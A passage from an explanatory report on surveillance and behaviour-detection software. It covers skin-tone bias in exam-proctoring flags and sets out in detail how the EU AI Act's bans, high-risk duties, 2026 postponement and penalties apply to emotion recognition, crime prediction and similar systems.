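Students with darker skin received about five times as many flags as those with lighter skin. Roughly four-fifths of that gap came from "missing from frame" flags, so most of it arose in face detection. Darker-skinned students were also significantly more likely to receive a medium or high priority for review, although 82% of all students received a low priority.

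Results differed little between men and women overall. The software detected men's faces slightly less often, contrary to what earlier research on faces would suggest. But women with darker skin were 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as women with lighter skin. This figure is less certain than the overall gap because it depends on only 24 darker-skinned women, who also had more internet interruptions than the other groups.

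To check whether the students behaved differently, Yoder-Himes and colleagues reviewed recordings of 298 of them. They saw possible cheating by 12 students, none of them Black. Only two of the 12 had a high priority score, while 46 students in the full sample did. Most high scores therefore did not match any cheating that reviewers could see, though reviewers can miss a lot, as the Twente results show.

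The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in whether students left the frame or covered part of their faces. They did not record how often this happened, so they cannot completely rule out that some students moved more. Lighting may also have contributed, since students with darker and medium skin were more often lit from behind or from the side. But lighting did not predict flags across the whole sample, and it did not differ significantly between Black and White students, even though these two groups received different numbers of flags. Poor face detection on darker skin remains the most likely main cause of the difference in flags.

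The study does not show that the flags led to unfair punishment. The university knew of only three formal cases in which instructors had used the software as evidence, each time to support other evidence. Informal suspicion would not appear in those records. On-screen warnings about a missing face may also harm students who are never accused, if they keep interrupting the exam. A student with poor eyesight who has to sit unusually close to the screen could be interrupted in the same way, but the sample included too few disabled students to test this.

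### The vendors' replies and later changes

Robin Pocornie, a student at VU Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio's face detection had failed to recognise her because of her dark skin. In its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio replies that poor lighting can affect anyone and that her glasses had caused the problem. It says she entered 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and the other after a two-minute delay. It adds that an outside audit found no significant bias.

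Dark skin reflects less light, so a face detector can fail to detect a dark-skinned student in a dim room where it would detect a lighter-skinned one. Asking some students to shine a lamp at their faces may solve the technical problem, but it gives them a burden that their classmates don't have.

On 17 October 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie, according to VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023). The university had shown that a poor connection and her glasses explained her difficulties, Erasmus Magazine (2023) reports. The institute did find that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint, which it left for seven months. The ruling decided one student's case and did not measure Proctorio's error rates for different groups, so it does not contradict the Louisville results,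 which also concerned another product.

Respondus has changed its software since the Louisville study. By August 2023 the company was checking with every code change that age, gender and skin tone did not affect results, according to FGCU's *Respondus Monitor Enhancements* (2023), a notice from a Florida university. Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor* describes face detection that works even in very dark rooms, and prompts that tell slouching students to tilt their cameras. Both features should reduce false "missing" flags, and the low-light detection could particularly help students with darker skin. Universities would need each group's error rates, measured in ordinary bedrooms on ordinary laptops, to know whether the gap has closed.

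In May 2024 Respondus let teachers choose between strict, standard and relaxed flagging, according to Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor* (2024). The strict setting flags a student when part of the face leaves the picture or the camera cannot see both eyes. The relaxed setting makes such flags less likely if the software can still tell that the student is there. The strict setting will probably produce more flags for students who rest their heads on their hands, and it still will not let the teacher see a phone on a student's lap.

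## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation that bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets conditions for others. Since February 2025 it has banned most software that infers the emotions of workers and students. It allows lie detectors at borders, and it places few or no requirements on many products that flag behaviour without identifying anyone.

The Act classifies each system by its intended use. It bans some systems, sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, and for a few others mainly requires that people be told about them. It places almost no requirements on the rest. Its duties apply to "providers", who develop or sell a system, and "deployers", such as the shops and police forces that use it.

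The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to the Act's bans. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers the high-risk class. Neither is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Biometric data and emotion recognition

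Under the Act, biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, way of walking or typing rhythm. Unlike the GDPR and British law, the Act does not require that the data can identify someone, so TfL's argument that its software made no biometric measurements would be much weaker in the EU.

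An emotion recognition system identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The word "intentions" matters more for policing, because it covers software that infers from someone's posture that they are about to start a fight.

The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of obvious expressions and gestures, unless the software uses them to infer an emotion. Counting how often a newsreader smiles is therefore not emotion recognition unless the software concludes that the newsreader is happy. Software that infers anger from the text of an email also falls outside the definition, because written words are not biometric data, but the definition does cover software that infers anger from the rhythm of someone's typing.

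The ban for workplaces and education mentions only emotions. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as also covering intentions, to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of emotion recognition. A court might disagree, since the legislators included "intentions" in the definition but not in the ban. The court's decision would matter to an employer who used cameras to predict from posture which warehouse workers were about to steal.

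### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 contains the prohibitions, three of which bear on behaviour detection.

The first bans predictions that a particular person will commit a crime if those predictions rest solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person from their data, including data on their behaviour or movements. The Act's examples of traits include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes a police tool that rates children as likely offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score, and considers it probably illegal. Xinjiang's platform also cast suspicion on people because of their relatives.

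The word "solely" narrows the ban, which does not apply when software supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Using other information may also take a system outside the ban, but the Commission wants that information to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force could not avoid the ban by adding a token variable. The ban does not cover forecasts for an area or predictions of administrative offences. It also does not usually cover a company that assesses customers in the ordinary course of protecting its own interests.

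A European police force that flagged drivers only because their journeys resembled those of past smugglers would be taking a legal risk. An overnight trip to a border is not directly linked to any crime, and applying a profile of earlier offenders to a new person is profiling. The force could argue in its defence that a journey is actual behaviour and not a personality trait.

The second ban covers inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The workplace includes vans, home offices and job interviews, and education includes admissions tests. The European Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may not monitor staff for burnout or general stress. An employer could measure the concentration of someone working with dangerous machinery, but could not then use the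 results to judge their performance.

This ban mostly does not apply to exam software. A university may track a student's eyes to detect hidden notes, but it may not use the same software to infer that the student is anxious.

The third ban stops police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. The technology usually compares the faces of passers-by with a database. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects of certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand.

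This ban would affect behaviour detection if an alert about someone's conduct triggered a live face search. Software that follows an unnamed person from camera to camera does not identify them in this sense unless it compares their biometric data with a database. If it tracks them by an item of clothing, such as a red scarf, it does not use biometric data.

### High-risk uses and their duties

Annex III lists uses that are legal under the Act but carry extra duties. These are the entries closest to the systems described so far:

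| Area | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Emotion recognition that Article 5 does not ban |
| Education | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests |
| Work | Monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour |
| Policing | Lie detectors; assessing the risk of offending, if not solely from profiling; profiling people during investigations |
| Borders | Lie detectors; assessing the security, migration or health risk that a traveller poses |

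A system does not come off the high-risk list merely because a person makes the final decision. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already finished, or checks past decisions for inconsistencies. Systems that profile people can never be exempted.

One of the European Commission's examples in the draft stretches this exemption. An invigilator suspects a student of cheating and uses software to confirm it from the student's keystrokes and mouse movements. The Commission would exempt the software because it improves a completed human activity. But the software evaluates the student's behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling. Its report could also make the invigilator more confident in a mistaken suspicion.

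The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, divides duties between the two groups. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in event logs and a means of human oversight. The provider must also check that the system meets the requirements, and can do this without an outside assessor for most of Annex III.

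Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people with the authority to overrule the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using the system. Public bodies must generally assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, unless the law permits the system's use for detecting or investigating crime.

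These duties would supply some of the evidence missing from earlier cases. A provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A buyer of exam software could then ask for error rates by skin tone. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without setting a minimum, and does not require anyone to publish the precision of alerts in use. Most high-risk systems must appear in a public EU database, but police and border systems go in a section the public cannot see.

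### Classifying five systems

The table gives the most likely class for each system and a change that could alter it.

| System | Likely class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall detector in a station | Neither banned nor high-risk | Inferring suicidal intent |
| Shop gesture detector | Probably neither | Inferring that a customer intends to steal |
| Driver-fatigue camera | Neither, if used only for safety | Using the results to evaluate drivers |
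| Call-centre emotion score | Banned for agents, high-risk for customers | Analysing only a transcript |
| Border lie detector | High-risk | Predicting criminal intent |

A fall detector on a railway platform may process biometric data, since it analyses how a body moves, but it does not infer emotion or intention. Annex III covers some infrastructure, such as roads and electricity, but not railways, so the detector is probably not high-risk. Product-safety law can separately make AI built into rail equipment high-risk. That is unlikely to affect a camera that calls a member of staff, though it might affect one that stops trains. The detector's status is more doubtful if the operator adds an alert for someone pacing near the platform edge. If the software itself labels that person suicidal, it has inferred a mental state from movement and probably counts as emotion recognition.

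**A shop gesture detector** is harder to classify. In its draft, the European Commission says that software detecting whether a product goes into a basket or bag does not use biometric data "when it only performs object recognition". Veesion's software may not meet that condition, because it also analyses how customers move their hands and bodies. If it does use biometric data, alerts that describe an intention, such as that a customer is about to steal a cheese, would make the software high-risk, whereas an alert that the customer put the cheese in a coat describes only a visible act. The message "suspicious gesture close to the body" is hard to place in either category. The ban on crime prediction probably doesn't apply, because the shop is protecting its own stock.

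**A driver-fatigue camera** measures a physical state, which the definition of emotion excludes. If it only warns the driver, it is also outside the entry on monitoring workers. A European employer that used it to score drivers, as Amazon does in the United States, would be using a high-risk system. The European Commission is less consistent about attention. It treats a driver's loss of focus as a physical state, giving drowsiness and sudden illness as examples, but its earlier guidelines treat software that infers students' interest and attention as banned emotion recognition. A camera that detects daydreaming in a driver who is wide awake could fit either description.

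In a call centre, for example, an employer may not use emotion scores to track agents' anger, but may use them to find angry customers, subject to the high-risk rules. A recording usually contains both voices, so the software has to separate them reliably. The European Commission's non-binding guidance would also allow emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if the results do not affect the working relationship, but the Act itself contains no such exception. Analysing only a transcript would avoid the ban, because text is not biometric data, but scoring agents from transcripts would still be high-risk because it is a way of monitoring workers.

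Annex III explicitly lists border lie detectors as high-risk, whether they analyse the voice, the face or the eyes. They remain high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision, because the officer may rely on them too much. In the draft, the European Commission accepts that tools predicting criminal intent from gaze or speech at a border may fall under the ban on crime prediction. A court would have to decide whether a system like iBorderCtrl, which asked about the contents of suitcases, predicts an offence or only judges whether an answer is truthful. Annex III does not authorise the use of lie detectors, so a border authority would still need a basis in other law.

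### Flagging conduct without naming anyone

The largest gap appears near the end of the draft's chapter on policing, where the European Commission lists systems that police could generally use without triggering the high-risk rules for law enforcement. The list includes software that detects weapons and other objects. It also includes software that detects running, raised arms, a fighting stance or a position suggesting that someone is holding a weapon, provided it does not identify the person.

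The gun detector at Kenwood High School would therefore probably be neither banned nor subject to the high-risk duties if a European school installed it. Annex III covers education, but its entry on prohibited behaviour applies only during tests. The Commission expressly excludes software that monitors corridors and canteens for bullying. Detecting most of the eight events in the French Olympic trial, such as abandoned objects and excessive crowding, would also fall outside Annex III.

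The boundary depends heavily on how the provider describes the output. In another part of the draft, a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" from gait and facial movement is high-risk because it infers anger. A camera that flags a fighting stance could use nearly the same measurements without being classed as high-risk. TfL's trigger, "Arms raised, acts of aggression", would fit both descriptions.

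The two documents are also hard to reconcile on which software is high-risk. In the 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers it legal for software to detect behaviour suggesting that someone in a crowd is preparing a crime, if a person meaningfully reviews the result, but says that police systems allowed on this ground are high-risk. Under the 2026 draft, software that flags unusual movements is generally not high-risk. The cameras in Mannheim and Hamburg, which look for movements supposedly typical of someone preparing a crime, could plausibly fall into either category.

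A number-plate reader that looks for a particular vehicle is not high-risk, although the Commission warns that reconstructing people's travel patterns could lead to excessive surveillance. At borders, software that marks a named driver as a migration risk because the car's journey took unusually long is on the list of high-risk uses. Software that marks the car for a technical inspection for the same reason is not, although the driver may end up in the same inspection lane.

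A system that the AI Act does not prohibit may still be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that data-protection law applies separately. Under the GDPR, an operator needs a legal basis, must collect no more data than necessary and must tell people about the collection. The operator must also assess the risks before systematically monitoring a public place on a large scale. Police come under a separate directive, which bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

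In a 2022 case about screening air passengers' records, the Court of Justice required a person to check each match individually, using objective criteria, to find false positives and prevent discrimination. The ruling concerned a different law from the AI Act, but it offers a useful standard for human review, which a guard who glances at a clip and follows the customer would not meet.

Data-protection law fills only part of the gap. Its duties fall mainly on whoever decides to use the data, such as the shop or railway, and much less on a company that only sells the software. It does not require the seller to test a detector for bias before putting it on the market.

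### The timetable after the digital omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

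| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans described above |
| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaking the bans |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans, on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

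*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, sets out the further bans, none of which concern behaviour detection. The postponement matters much more, because the body camera that flags aggression and the border lie detector will not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for another year.

Some systems may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. The original Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules started, unless their design later changed significantly, though public authorities had until August 2030 to comply. The omnibus appears to move the exemption's cut-off date along with the start of the rules, which would give vendors 16 more months to sell systems under the old conditions.

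Late guidance was one reason for the delay. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission was due to publish its high-risk guidelines by 2 February 2026, and more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause. The Commission published the draft only in May. In its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the software vendor Secure Privacy expected the final version by the end of the year.

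One amendment in the omnibus could make bias audits easier. It extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. For example, a company testing whether its face detector fails more often on darker skin needs to know the skin tone of the people in the test.

### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to SAIG's Dutch guide *Artikel 5 verboden AI-praktijken*. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000 for breaking a ban.

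Each country decides to what extent it can fine its public authorities. A government could therefore exempt its police from fines, even though the rules on crime prediction and live identification are aimed mainly at police.

It is unclear whether any authority has fined anyone under Article 5 for emotion recognition or crime prediction. The known penalties in this field, including those against Budapest Bank and the French property company, came under the GDPR. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. That will make early cases slow, since investigators must establish what a product infers as well as how it is marketed.

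### Whether the bans are too narrow

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes Article 5's restrictions as limited in scope. The ban on emotion inference is the best example. The Act justifies it partly by doubts about whether software can infer emotions, citing limited reliability and cultural differences. Those doubts apply equally at borders and in police interviews, where the Act allows the technology.

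The legislators' other reason for the ban was the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. But an asylum seeker facing a border guard has even less power than most employees, and the Act acknowledges that policing also involves a significant imbalance. The legislators' reasons therefore support a wider ban.

The experiment with 32 volunteers came nowhere near showing that the score measures deception. Defenders can reply that high-risk duties will force vendors to test their products, and that an officer can treat the result as one clue among several. Those arguments support using a weak but valid measurement, but not a score that has yet to be shown to measure deception.

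The Act also excludes systems used only for national security. An intelligence service could use a prediction tool that would be illegal for the police, provided it did not also use the tool for law enforcement.

### Whether they are too broad

The opposite complaint is strongest for emotion recognition that people choose to use on themselves. The European Commission's draft classes a smartwatch as high-risk if it infers its owner's mood from heart rate or voice, even if nobody else sees the result. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicts that makers of wearable devices will object. They would have a good case, because the owner can take off the watch and a wrong label need not affect anyone's job or liberty. It is hard to defend stricter rules for that watch than for a police camera that flags a fighting stance.

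The workplace ban may also block some useful products. An employee might welcome an early warning of burnout that is kept private from their employer. The Commission allows medical uses, but it limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and does not accept general well-being as a medical reason. Blocking such products is a real drawback, though it is hard to guarantee that consent is voluntary when the employer supplies the device.

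Better emotion recognition software would weaken the scientific case for the ban, but not the objection to employers monitoring how workers feel. A ban on drawing conclusions about individuals from unvalidated signals, with an exception for tools whose results only the user sees, would address more of both sides' complaints than the current ban, which depends on where the software is used.

### Limits in other jurisdictions

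Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators worldwide began with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Few other places have a general ban on emotion recognition.

| Jurisdiction | Rule or proposal | Effect on emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| EU, platform work | A directive that countries had to implement by 2 December 2026 | Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state |
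| Illinois | A 2020 law on AI in video interviews | Employers must explain the analysis and get the applicant's consent |
| Illinois | A 2008 law on biometric privacy | Companies need consent to scan face geometry or record a voiceprint |
| California | Bills introduced in 2022 and 2025 | Would bar employers from using it in workplace monitoring |
| Brazil | A bill the Senate passed in December 2024 | Would treat it as high-risk |
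| Britain | A parliamentary committee's recommendation of September 2026 | Would ban it |

The EU's platform-work rule is stricter than the AI Act in that it is not limited to biometric data, so a delivery company could not avoid it by analysing a courier's messages instead of their voice.

The Illinois interview law relies on consent, which is weak protection for someone who needs the job. The state's biometric privacy law is stronger because people can sue for damages themselves, and students have used it against exam-software companies. But it applies only if the software captures one of the identifiers it lists, so a program that measured loudness and pauses without making a voiceprint could fall outside it. California's first bill, which failed, was closer to the EU's approach because it would have prohibited the practice whether or not the worker agreed.
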